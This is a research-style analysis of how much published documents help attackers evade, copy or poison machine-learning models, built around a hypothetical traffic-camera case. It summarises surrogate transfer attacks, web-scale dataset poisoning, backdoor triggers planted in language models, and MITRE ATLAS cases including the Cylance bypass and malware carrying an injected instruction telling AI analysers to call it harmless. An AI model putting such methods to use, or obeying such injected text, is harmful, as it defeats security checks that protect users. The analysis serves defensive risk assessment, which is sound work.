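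Surrogates that have less in common with the target can still be dangerous. Mamede and colleagues calculated how often an attacker would succeed by choosing the best surrogate and attack for each picture. The average success rate was 96.4 per cent with every other detector available, and 64.5 per cent without any surrogate that had the target's exact architecture or its complete set of fake images. Both figures are upper limits, because a real attacker does not know in advance which surrogate will work on which picture. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports similar results for ordinary photographs. A basic attack prepared on four convolutional networks at once, an older kind of image model, succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on those networks and 32 to 68 per cent of the time on four models built wholly or partly on the newer transformer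 design.

The detectors did not perform especially well, which may have made some of them easy to attack. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and nobody has repeated the experiment on vehicle cameras or anything similar.

### Training data and evasion

An attacker can use a model's training data to help build a surrogate model for an evasion attack, or can target the data itself in a poisoning attack.

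The evidence on the first use is mixed. Sharing training data added 3 points to one of Mamede and colleagues' attacks and 19 to the other. The larger figure probably overstates the value of having the exact dataset, because their non-matching detectors had learned from a different kind of fake, such as edited faces instead of swapped ones. The haulier's own photographs of lorries would be much more similar to the firm's.

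Two older studies of handwritten digits seem to disagree about how much this knowledge helps. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) took away parts of the attacker's knowledge one at a time. The attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time with full knowledge, about 19 per cent when the attacker had only most of the training digits, and 10 per cent when the surrogate had one layer fewer than the target. Demontis and colleagues gave their attackers none of the target's training digits. Attacks built with a simple neural network, trained on fewer than 1,200 of the attacker's own digits, still caused an average error of 58 per cent across the targets when the changes to the images were medium-sized. With five times as many digits, the error was 66 per cent.

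The difference probably comes from the attacks. Demontis and colleagues made the largest change allowed, to make the surrogate as wrong as possible, which leaves a margin for differences between models. Suciu and colleagues aimed for one particular wrong answer while altering few pixels. If so, an attacker without the exact dataset can often use similar pictures and a stronger change instead. A published list of roads and times of day would then help the attacker mainly by showing which pictures to take.

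In Suciu and colleagues' evasion tests, the biggest loss came when the attacker did not know about a border of three or six pixels that the target could see. Attacks that appeared to work 67 and 86 per cent of the time on the surrogate then worked only 3 and 7 per cent of the time on the target. They compare this to attacking a self-driving car without knowing its camera's angle. The camera firm's datasheet gives the image size but no details of cropping, so the haulier could make the same mistake. Attacks such as CW-EOT may be less sensitive to this mistake because they allow for small shifts.

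### Published data sources and poisoning

An attacker who wants to poison a model can use a list of its data sources to decide where to put the tampered examples. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) warned that taking data from untrusted sources exposes a model to poisoning, and studied poisoned images that transfer from one network to another.

The best-known demonstration is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). Many large image collections are published as lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after somebody checked them. Some of the web domains expire in the meantime, and anyone who buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the pictures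 in either of two collections with hundreds of millions of entries. They also described a weakness in collections built from regular copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Someone who can predict when a site will be copied can make a change just before then, and moderators may not remove it until after the copy is made.

A fairly simple remedy for the first weakness is for the publisher of the list to add a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that the downloading program can discard any file that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten collections they had studied, six added such checks. The check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized, so developers lose some harmless data and may switch it off. It can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the publisher took the fingerprint.

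Two other findings suggest that poisoning is easier than an attacker's small share of a large dataset would imply. First, the attacker does not need to control the labels. Suciu and colleagues designed a poisoning attack that adds only correctly labelled examples and found it practical against four different systems. Second, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. If image models behave similarly, a larger dataset protects them less than one might expect.

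For the camera firm, timing matters more than quantity. The dissertation names the free image collection that the engineer used, but the firm already has its own copy, so nothing the haulier does to the collection now can affect a model trained on that copy. The name would help the haulier only if the firm downloaded the collection again to train a later version, or if another firm read the dissertation and used the same source. The haulier would also need a way to get pictures into the collection.

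Knowing the training settings can also help an attacker a little. Demontis and colleagues found that poisoned data transferred best when the surrogate model used to make it was about as complex as the target, and a dissertation's table of hyperparameters may reveal the target's complexity. But they made their poisoned data using older kinds of classifier, and neural networks resisted some of it well.

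### Being told a fact and guessing it

Most of these experiments compare a matching surrogate with one that does not match. The second premise is about something slightly different, the gain from reading the fact in a document, and an attacker who has not read it may still guess right. Let *m* be the success rate with a matching surrogate, *u* the rate with an unmatched one and *g* now the chance of guessing correctly. Reading the fact then adds

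(1 − *g*) × (*m* − *u*).

The 22-point gain from knowing the exact architecture shrinks if the attacker could have guessed it. If the target is equally likely to use any of six architectures, the attacker guesses right one time in six, and knowing the architecture adds about 19 points. If half of all firms use the same popular architecture and the attacker assumes it, knowing the architecture adds 11 points.

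Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, show how far apart the two quantities can be. They studied a single fact, whether the developer had defended a model against this sort of attack, using nine attacks and 181 models. Matching mattered a lot. On one standard set of small pictures, defended models made errors 12.3 per cent of the time without any attack. Under one of the strongest attacks, errors rose to 15.7 per cent when the surrogate was undefended and to 29.5 per cent when it was defended too. (*Defense That Attacks* (2025) and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that defended surrogates, or surrogates with a similar defence, suit defended targets.)

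Yet in that case, being told about the defence did not help the attacker, because the developer does better by defending the model whichever surrogate the attacker picks, so the attacker can assume there is a defence. Fenaux and colleagues modelled all 18 combinations of attack and image dataset as a game between attacker and developer. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of them, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points.

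Those figures may be too low for real suppliers. In the game, the developer cares only about attacks, but the defended models were less accurate on ordinary pictures, by about six points on one set and four on the other. A firm that sells its model on accuracy might well leave it undefended, and an attacker would then learn more from a datasheet that states whether the model is defended.

### The published facts in order of value

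The ranking below covers evasion of image models. It is a judgement, because the experiments used different models, attacks and measures of success. Except in the last row, the figures are for a match or for full use of the fact, with no allowance for guessing.

| Published fact | What experiments found | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parent model | Up to 92.6–95.9% success at forcing a chosen answer (Wang and colleagues); close to full access on three detectors (Musso and colleagues) | Worth far less if the firm retrained every layer |
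| 2. How much of the parent the firm retrained | The most important detail of fine-tuning (Arakelyan and colleagues) | Useful only with the parent |
| 3. Exact architecture | 13–22 points (Mamede and colleagues) | Deepfake detectors only |
| 4. Kind of pretraining | 9–21 points (Mamede and colleagues) | The parent's name usually reveals it |
| 5. Training data | 3–19 points (Mamede and colleagues) | Similar pictures may do nearly as well |
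| 6. Broad family of architecture | 4–7 points (Mamede and colleagues) | Easy to guess |
| 7. Whether the model is defended | 0–1 point (Fenaux and colleagues) | Assumes a developer who cares only about attacks |

The details of cropping and other image preparation might belong near the top, but the evidence is one small digit model from 2018.

These gaps are much larger than the one percentage point that naming the parent added in the earlier invented example, but the two are not directly comparable. In the experiments, an attack always takes place and the altered picture reaches the model exactly as prepared. The city's risk also depends on whether any haulier tries an attack, and on whether a printed pattern still works on a wet, dirty, moving lorry. A 20-point advantage in the laboratory could easily shrink to one point on the road.

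None of these experiments measures how much several other kinds of published fact help an attacker. They do not compare poisoners who had a list of data sources with poisoners who did not; Carlini and colleagues showed what tampering would cost someone who already had the list. Nor do they test the value of knowing the number of training photographs, a dissertation's account of failed methods, a model card's section on limitations or the accuracy figures for each class. Yet if the datasheet shows that the cameras often confuse large vans with small lorries, the haulier might do better to buy smaller lorries than to train a surrogate.

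## Recorded attacks and replications that began with public documents

In the experiments on surrogates, researchers decided in advance what the attacker knew. Real attackers have to find the facts first, and may not try. Records of individual attacks give some idea of what documents contribute in practice. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has 68 such records, of which 50 are labelled "exercise", mostly for attacks by researchers or authorised teams, and 18 are labelled "incident". The labels are loose, and in one "incident" outside researchers discovered that anyone could register for the private code store of Clearview AI, a face recognition company.

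### The cases that start with reading

MITRE breaks each case into steps and assigns each step to a technique. Of the first 39 cases (CS0000 to CS0038), eight begin with a search of technical publications. All eight are exercises, and none of the 11 incidents in the set begins that way.

| Target | Attacker | First step in MITRE's record | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of malware traffic | The vendor's own researchers | A paper on a similar detector | Tests of disguised traffic |
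| Detector of botnet web addresses | The vendor's own researchers | Papers on such detectors | Final test only |
| Cylance antivirus | A security firm | Talks and patents | The whole product |
| Three translation services | University researchers | Papers on architectures and datasets | Millions of queries |
| GPT-2 language model | University researchers | The developer's documentation | None to the withheld version |
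| Internal Microsoft service | Microsoft's red team | Documents not named | Model file and training data |
| New Microsoft product | Microsoft's red team | Documents not named | Queries |
| Commercial face identification service | MITRE's red team | Documents not named | An account and queries |

In the first two cases, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked their employer's products. The papers they read described other detectors of the same general kind. For the traffic detector, they trained a surrogate, based on a published design, on about 60 million traffic records. The surrogate resembled the real detector in its training data and performance. An outsider with the same paper could not have checked this resemblance. Palo Alto could not have stopped anyone from reading the paper by editing its own documents, because other researchers had written it.

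The attack on the new Microsoft product is the closest match to the NCSC's warning about parent models. The team identified the product's public base model, obtained it and used it to attack the product. MITRE does not say how the team identified the model, and a team inside the company may not have needed a document to do so.

MITRE added all eight cases in late 2020. They are among its first 13 cases, and none of the next 26 is of the same kind. Many of the later cases involve chatbots and assistants, which an attacker can question directly. Two of the 26 do begin with reading, but about attack methods in general. In one of these, Kaspersky researchers attacked one of their company's own malware detectors. The company confirmed on its website that it used machine learning in its products, which could help an attacker choose a target, but the researchers learned which features the detector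 used by taking apart the software on the user's computer.

### Cylance's malware detector

Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a file was malicious. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to make the product accept most malicious files as harmless. In MITRE's account of the attack, the researchers first read Cylance's patents and heard or read its public talks.

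The researchers' own account, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), starts with the product. They switched on detailed logging and found that the software recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Then they began to take the code apart. The account first mentions patents and talks at this point, one of which described the scoring engine as an "ensemble", meaning a group of models. A component with that word in its name led the researchers to the model file. Cylance had encrypted the file, but the product needed the key to read it, so the key was in the product too.

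The researchers could now score files on their own computer and study how the model used its roughly 7,000 features. They found a short list of exceptions, which they guessed Cylance had added to correct mistakes, and used it to identify a harmless program that the main model might favour. When they added material from that program to a known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to +999. The method worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

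In Biggio and Roli's notation, the researchers got *X*, *f* and *w* from the product. They also found a clue about *f* in the documents, a word that appeared in the code as well. The clue may have saved time, since Cylance had deliberately made the code hard to read, but Skylight does not say how much. SC Media's news report listed the logs, code, patents and talks together, which makes the documents look more important than they were. Cylance could have withheld details from its talks, but it could not have obtained its patents without the applications eventually becoming public.

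Cylance accepted that the flaw was real. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that manipulating one type of feature could lead the model to a wrong conclusion "in limited circumstances". It added controls to detect such manipulation, strengthened the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Its response did not address the talks or patents.

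The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a reported success rate of about 85 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in Cylance's internal tests. Either rate would make the attack easy. Cylance told the center that it had fully fixed the problem by 21 July, three days after Skylight published. The center doubted that the patch would stop all similar methods, and in September Skylight reported that its original method still worked on the home edition. Skylight could not check Cylance's statement that the business edition was safe.

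Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called Skylight irresponsible for publishing without warning Cylance first. Skylight's post was itself a public document about the model, and it was far more useful to attackers than the patents because it explained how the scoring worked and what sort of change would defeat it.

### Copying translation services

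In 2020 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, copied the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran and used the copies to prepare attacks on the originals. According to MITRE, they first used published papers to identify the datasets and architectures behind the services, then gathered similar ones.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) say in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* that they did not know the services' architectures, settings or training data. For the German copies, they sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public research dataset to each service, then trained their own models on the translations. They compared the services' scores on different parts of the dataset to confirm that the companies had not trained on it. The copies used a large Transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in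 2017. The literature gave them a method for building a good translation model, which is less help than MITRE's first step suggests.

Before attacking the real services, the researchers tested how much it mattered if the copy differed from the original. They trained their own "victim" model and copied it under different conditions. They measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. They also used BLEU to measure how closely the copy's output matched the victim's. The victim's quality score was 34.6.

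| How the copy differed | Training data needed | Quality | Similarity to victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1× | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Different source sentences | 3× | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Different architecture | 1× | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Both | 3× | 33.8 | 63.2 |

A copier who got both the architecture and the data wrong lost only 0.6 points of quality. Similarity fell by 6.5 points to 63.2, still slightly higher than the 62.1 that the researchers measured between two Transformers whose training differed only in its random starting point. For someone who wants a working copy, then, documents that reveal the architecture and data do little more than reduce the number of queries needed.

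The value of that saving depends on what queries cost. Wallace and colleagues estimated that translating their English sentences would cost $12,803 through Google's paid service, or about $10 in computing through a free online demonstration. If an attacker without the right source sentences needed three times as much text, the extra cost would be about $25,600 with the paid service and $20 with the free demonstration. These figures are rough, because the tripling comes from a much smaller experiment, but they suggest that a supplier with a free, unlimited demonstration gains almost nothing by hiding its data sources from copiers.

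Similarity matters more, though, when the aim is to attack a service rather than copy it. Inputs produced with the copies also fooled the real services 11 to 23 per cent of the time, depending on the service and the kind of attack. The researchers then tried a model of the same design trained on the public dataset's own translations, without querying Google. Its attacks worked on Google 8.8 per cent of the time, about half the rate of the copy.

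This case separates the value of reading from the value of access more clearly than any of the other seven. Public knowledge alone gave about half the result that the copy did, and the queries added the rest. But the 8.8 per cent does not measure the value of facts about Google's service, because the model relied on a general design and on data that Google had not used. The researchers also did not test attacks from the mismatched copies, so it is unclear how much a wrong architecture would have weakened them. They proposed to the three companies a defence that slightly alters some translations so that copies learn less well. In their tests it cut the success rate of one transferred attack from 38 to 27 per cent, with some loss of translation quality.

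### Rebuilding GPT-2

Of the eight cases, only the replication of GPT-2 relied mainly on published material. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019. *How To Make Custom AI-Generated Text With GPT-2* recounts that OpenAI published a paper, code for running the model and smaller versions of it, but held back the full version out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI also withheld the training data and the code used to assemble it, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

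OpenAI planned to release GPT-2 in stages. By August it had published a version with 774 million parameters, about half the full model's 1.5 billion. That month a group at Brown University released its own 1.5-billion-parameter version, called OpenGPT-2. Two of the group's members, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were 23 and 24.

MITRE describes how they replicated GPT-2. They learned about the dataset, architecture and training settings from OpenAI's documentation. They took the public code of Grover, a similar language model, and changed its training objective (the task a model learns to perform during training) to match GPT-2's. They rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description, but had to make some choices themselves. For instance, they discarded documents of fewer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad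 Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. They then trained the model for free on Google's computers, through a programme open to academics. Wired magazine valued the computing at about $50,000.

They started from Grover's training settings instead of OpenAI's, so the published table of settings apparently helped them little. The description of the data helped more, because without it they would have had to guess which kinds of text OpenAI had collected. The finished model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most test datasets.

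In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy of delay relied on such models being hard to replicate. Their success in replicating GPT-2 shows that withholding the full model's parameters did not keep its abilities exclusive for long once a good description was public. But OpenAI had wanted to slow the model's spread, and it got a delay of about six months. Nobody knows how much longer the replication would have taken without OpenAI's paper. Grover and other public models would still have provided a starting point.

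Someone with the same facts could also have failed. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes a separate attempt that ran into many undocumented problems with Google's specialised processors, which took trial and error to solve. AI agents that replicate papers may since have made such problems easier to overcome.

OpenAI released its own full model in November 2019. People kept using the Brown group's dataset, OpenWebText, after the dispute. In April 2023 they were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, and Brown University credits it with helping experts understand the technology. MITRE says that a malicious group could have followed the same procedure, but it records no misuse of the copy.

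The Brown group's replication of GPT-2 supports the second premise for attackers who want a model with the same abilities, but it provides little evidence about evasion. A competitor of the camera firm could use the engineer's dissertation much as the Brown group used OpenAI's paper, and would need only a model that classified vehicles equally well. The haulier needs a model that makes the same mistakes as the city's cameras, and the Brown group never tested whether its model shared GPT-2's mistakes.

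### The scores in Proofpoint's email headers

The NCSC's revised warning cites an attack on Proofpoint, a company that filters email, as an example of what people can do with public information, but the recorded steps don't support that description very well.

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left numerical scores for each message in the header, the technical part of an email that most people never look at. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of it. With the copy, they found which words raised or lowered a score, then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through.

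None of the steps MITRE lists involves a publication. The information was public only in that people who could send messages through the filter and see the results could read it. The case does support the NCSC's broader advice to minimise an adversary's knowledge, since the scores made copying much easier. A supplier that wanted to prevent a similar attack would remove the scores from its product's output. Reviewing brochures and papers before release would not have helped.

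Cylance's logs are a similar example. In both cases the attackers learned most from information the developers had probably included to help customers or engineers diagnose problems. A supplier that counts only its publications as disclosure would overlook this information.

### Incidents, including those of 2025 and 2026

The 11 incidents among the first 39 cases began in much more ordinary ways. In one, thieves bought photographs of faces on a black market and turned them into videos to fool a Shanghai tax office's face recognition system. In others, attackers used stolen passwords or searched the internet for unprotected computers.

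A fraud against California's unemployment office is the closest any of these cases comes to an attacker reading a supplier's documents. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false claims and received at least $3.4 million. He passed ID.me's identity check by wearing the same wig in a forged driving licence and in a photograph of himself. MITRE cites public pages where ID.me explains the steps of its check, but it does not say that he read them. He would have learned the steps anyway by applying. As in the camera case, the supplier had published the information and its customer lost the money.

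One incident did depend on a published detail, though the detail was about software, not a model. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, and some installations fetched it instead of the real one. The attacker had to know the component's name, which was easy to find because PyTorch is open source.

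Seven of the 18 incidents date from 2025 or 2026. MITRE's summaries of them do not mention anyone using a published account of a model's parent, architecture or training data. Two of the seven still show what attackers do without such facts.

In June 2025, Check Point Research found experimental malware containing a message that instructed any language model examining the malware to report it as harmless. The message did not work on the models Check Point tried. Its wording was generic, so the attacker may not have known which models would read it, and better information might have helped.

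The second case is the largest attempt in the catalogue to copy a model. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to collect answers from its model Claude and train their own models on them. Wallace and colleagues had used broadly the same method on translation services. The companies' expert staff can read every paper Anthropic publishes, but they still needed to query the model.

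In one exercise, a Microsoft team studied the published code of a tool that lets Claude work on software projects, and used what it learned to make the tool reveal a secret key. Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it six days later. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Cato Networks began by reading published material about how the software company Atlassian had connected AI to its customer support system. In both cases the useful facts were about what the AI could access and do, which model cards and datasheets may not cover. Neither attack required knowing how the model was trained.

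### How much the missing evidence shows

It is tempting to conclude that real attackers don't read documents about models. But because reading leaves few traces, investigators may simply miss it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of attackers who read such documents and *d* the chance that an investigator discovers and records it when they do. If the incidents are independent, the chance that none of the 11 records any reading is

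(1 − *sd*)¹¹.

The 11 incidents cannot show whether half of attackers read the documents or none do, unless investigators are good at detecting it. Suppose half do. If investigators always detected it, the chance of finding no sign of it in any of the 11 incidents would be about 1 in 2,000, so finding none would be strong evidence that fewer than half read them. If investigators detected it half the time, the chance would be 4 per cent. If they detected it one time in ten, which seems more realistic, the chance would be 57 per cent, and finding none would be unsurprising.

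The record of exercises has the opposite bias, because researchers routinely read the literature and write down what they read, and MITRE's format encourages a neat sequence that starts with reconnaissance. In the Cylance and translation cases, MITRE's first step gives documents a larger role than the researchers' own accounts do. The eight exercises are therefore a poor guide to how often reading determines whether an attack succeeds.

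The methods used in the incidents are better evidence than the lack of recorded reconnaissance, because investigators can often see them. A wig, a stolen password or a blurred logo works the same way whichever parent model the system was built on. If attackers had been making good use of dissertations and model cards, some would probably have used attacks that depend on that knowledge, such as a pattern prepared on the right parent model. None of the 11 incidents involved one. Such an attack might go unnoticed, however, because a successful evasion looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, and the city would probably blame bad light for a misclassified lorry.

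The haulier also has less access than most attackers in the catalogue, who could buy the product, open an account or send as many queries as they liked. The closest precedent is an exercise in which MITRE's own team defeated a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern. The team collected publicly available pictures, trained a surrogate model on them and used it to design the pattern, all of which the haulier could do. But the team also had an account, which it used to query the service and find out whose faces the model recognised. The haulier has no account with the city's cameras, so the datasheet and dissertation would have to make up for that, and none of the recorded cases tests whether documents can.

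## Combining documents from several suppliers

A company that builds and runs its own model can review everything it publishes about the model, but nobody in the camera case can do this because the documents come from three separate publishers. The city, which would suffer from a successful attack, controls none of them.

Attackers look beyond the organisation they mean to attack. In *Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Reconnaissance Techniques*, Roy, Sharmin and colleagues (2021) sort reconnaissance by whether the information comes from third parties, people, or the target's own systems. One of their examples is the group that took $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, which also studied a bank's remote connection to an outside vendor with access to SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment instructions. The group later used what it learned to build malware. Spying on a network this way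 is much harder than reading a brochure. Roy and colleagues also point out that defenders are less likely to notice reconnaissance from outside the network.

### Who gains and who loses

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Suppose naming the parent model in the datasheet earns the camera firm £8,000 in extra profit, because careful buyers prefer a product they can check. It also saves other buyers £3,000 in testing and costs the city the £20,000 in expected losses from the earlier example. All these figures are invented.

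| | Firm names the parent | Firm leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera firm | +£8,000 | £0 |
| Other buyers | +£3,000 | £0 |
| City | −£20,000 | £0 |
| Total | −£9,000 | £0 |

The firm names the parent, because it gains £8,000 and loses nothing. Taken together, the parties would be £9,000 better off if it didn't.

In principle the city could pay the firm £10,000 to leave the name out, and both would be better off. A contract that made the firm liable for part of the city's losses could have much the same effect. With these figures, the firm would leave the name out if it had to bear more than 40 per cent of the losses. Too much liability could also lead the firm to withhold a name that is worth publishing. If the city's expected loss were only £10,000, naming the parent would leave everyone together £1,000 better off. A firm liable for the whole loss would still withhold the name, because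 it would compare £10,000 in compensation with £8,000 in profit and ignore the £3,000 that other buyers save.

Either arrangement requires the city to know what to bargain about. Its contract is with the contractor that installed the cameras, and it may not know that the datasheet names the parent model. It could ask for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and software in the product, but that wouldn't show who else had published the same facts. The university and the parent model's maker have no contract with the city. And if five cities use the same cameras, each would rather another city paid the firm to keep quiet.

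### Four documents about one camera

Aggregation means combining facts that are harmless one by one into a picture that is not. To see whether this could happen in the camera case, suppose that the firm follows the NCSC's advice and deletes the parent's name from its datasheet. The haulier then finds four other documents:

- The engineer's dissertation compares six public models as possible parents. The firm chose one of them for its product later, so the dissertation does not identify it.
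- A case study on the firm's website names the city as a customer and mentions the chip inside the cameras.
- The chip maker's datasheet lists the public models that the chip can run and how many pictures a second it can process with each.
- The city's tender notice, a public invitation to bid for the contract, specifies a minimum number of pictures a second.

In the earlier version of the story, the city had published nothing, but public bodies in many countries have to advertise large contracts. Morla (2019), in *Ten AI Stepping Stones for Cybersecurity*, warned that transparency policies at government organisations can reveal a lot about their AI to attackers.

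Suppose the chip can run four of the six models, and only two of those four are fast enough for the tender. If the haulier considers the remaining candidates equally likely at each step, the chance of picking the right one rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 4, and then to 1 in 2.

| What the haulier has read | Candidates left | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| Dissertation only | 6 | 17% |
| Dissertation and tender notice | 6 | 17% |
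| Dissertation and case study | 6 | 17% |
| Dissertation, case study and chip datasheet | 4 | 25% |
| All four | 2 | 50% |

If knowing the exact architecture added 22 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success here, as it did in one of Mamede and colleagues' tests, the three extra documents would raise the haulier's chance by about 7 points. More than 5 of those points would come from the tender notice, which does not mention a model.

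Combining documents can therefore help an attacker identify a model, though real cases are less tidy than this example. The firm might have chosen a seventh model that the dissertation never considered, and the haulier would then have narrowed the list to two wrong models. Even alone, the dissertation could help an attacker, because it describes the training data. Documents can also help by confirming one another. If the tender dates from a few months after the dissertation, and the contract runs for five years with no provision for new software, the dissertation is more likely to describe the model now in the cameras.

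The example also shows why it is hard to say how much risk any one document adds. If the firm deletes the chip's name from its case study, the haulier is back to six candidates and the 7 points disappear. They also disappear if the chip maker withdraws its list. Either change alone would prevent all 7 points, and making both would prevent no more. A reviewer who read only the case study would see no risk in it, while one who had already read the other three documents would see quite a lot. In the formula (*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*, both *p* and *q* depend on what everybody else has published.

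The easiest remedy would be to leave the chip's name out of the case study. The firm would lose almost nothing by doing so, whereas the chip maker's customers need the list. But the person who approves case studies has probably never read the tender notice or the chip maker's datasheet.

### The objection that anything could be sensitive

By this reasoning, a city should hesitate to publish the frame rate it wants from a camera. The height of the poles and the name of the firm that repairs them might also be sensitive, because either could be useful when combined with other information. A rule this broad doesn't help a supplier decide what to leave out.

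American lawyers have argued about this for decades under the name "mosaic theory", mostly in disputes over requests for government records. David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of it in 2005. According to Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he treated it as a basic principle of intelligence gathering, in which items of little or no use separately become significant when combined. In 1982, the FBI's director described a test called "Operation Mosaic", according to the judgment in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), on FindLaw. He argued that someone could combine apparently innocuous records, released at different times, to learn about sensitive sources or investigations.

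The FBI's test might have been useful evidence of how well aggregation works. Ryan Shapiro, who brought the case, asked for the files on the test and did not get them. The appeals court ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained why some files were irrelevant to his request, or how it knew others had been destroyed.

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers the theory uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but observes that people usually use it to argue for doing something. Pozen also accepted the basic idea, but he objected that officials used it in ways nobody could disprove and thought it especially prone to abuse, as WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* reported. If an official says that a fact might matter in combination with some other, unnamed fact, nobody can prove the official wrong. Similarly, if the camera firm were embarrassed by its 91 per cent accuracy for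 vans, it could remove the figure and cite security.

One reply is to demand specifics, as the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) did. It let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if the compilation revealed an association or relationship that the individual items did not. That association or relationship had to meet the ordinary standard for secrecy, which required an official to be able to identify or describe the damage from disclosure. If there was significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information was to stay unclassified. The order also prohibited classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

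The camera firm could apply a similar test. To justify removing the chip's name, it would have to list the other documents, state what a reader could conclude from all of them, and estimate the loss. It can do this for the chip, but for the accuracy figure it would first have to name the documents that make the figure more dangerous. The figure may still help an attacker on its own, but the firm would have to defend that claim directly.

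Another reply is that people can test claims about aggregation. Pozen told WNYC about a court that tested a mosaic claim itself, rejected it and ordered the release of the records. A supplier could run a similar test by giving the documents to a colleague who doesn't know which parent model the product uses and asking them to identify it.

These replies answer most of the objection, because they replace a general worry with a claim that somebody can check. They are less helpful about who should check it. The order applied to information that the US government owned, produced or controlled, so one authority could decide about all the pieces, but the camera firm can't make the city rewrite a tender.

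### Reading a military's AI programme from its contracts

The best-documented attempts to piece together an AI programme from public records concern China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has studied the PLA's procurement records since at least 2021. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) used equipment contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used notices announcing who had won contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) used requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants to buy.

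| Study | Records | What the researchers learned | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (2021) | 343 AI contracts, out of more than 66,000 records from 2020 | 273 suppliers, most of them private firms founded after 2010 | Actual technical capabilities; total spending, beyond a minimum estimate |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 | 1,560 winners; nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners reported no state ownership | Classified contracts; indirect ties to the state |
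| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 | Which tasks the PLA wanted AI for, and how quickly | Whether the projects worked and the PLA adopted them |

According to CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat*, the 2021 team sorted its contracts by hand into seven kinds of use, then checked the sorting with an AI research assistant. In 2025, McFaul and colleagues relied much more on a language model. They searched for Chinese keywords and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each notice concerned AI. A person decided wherever the two methods disagreed. For the 2026 study, the same model translated the requests into English, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, checking against the Chinese text.

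One step in the 2025 study is a real case of aggregation. The award notices listed 439 organisations that had each won at least two contracts. McFaul and colleagues looked up every one on its own website and in public business registers, and credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent company, which left 338 organisations. Finding out which groups supplied the most required both the notices, which listed the winner of each contract, and the websites and registers, which showed which companies belonged to which groups.

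The records left out a great deal. McFaul and colleagues found prices for 2,090 contracts, worth $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. The 2021 study had estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The two studies used different definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the visible contracts are probably a small part of total spending. The records also contain almost no information about how well the systems perform.

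Outsiders also have trouble checking these studies. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual requests, partly because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) reported that dozens of procurement documents in six months had called for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters could not verify all the tenders, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

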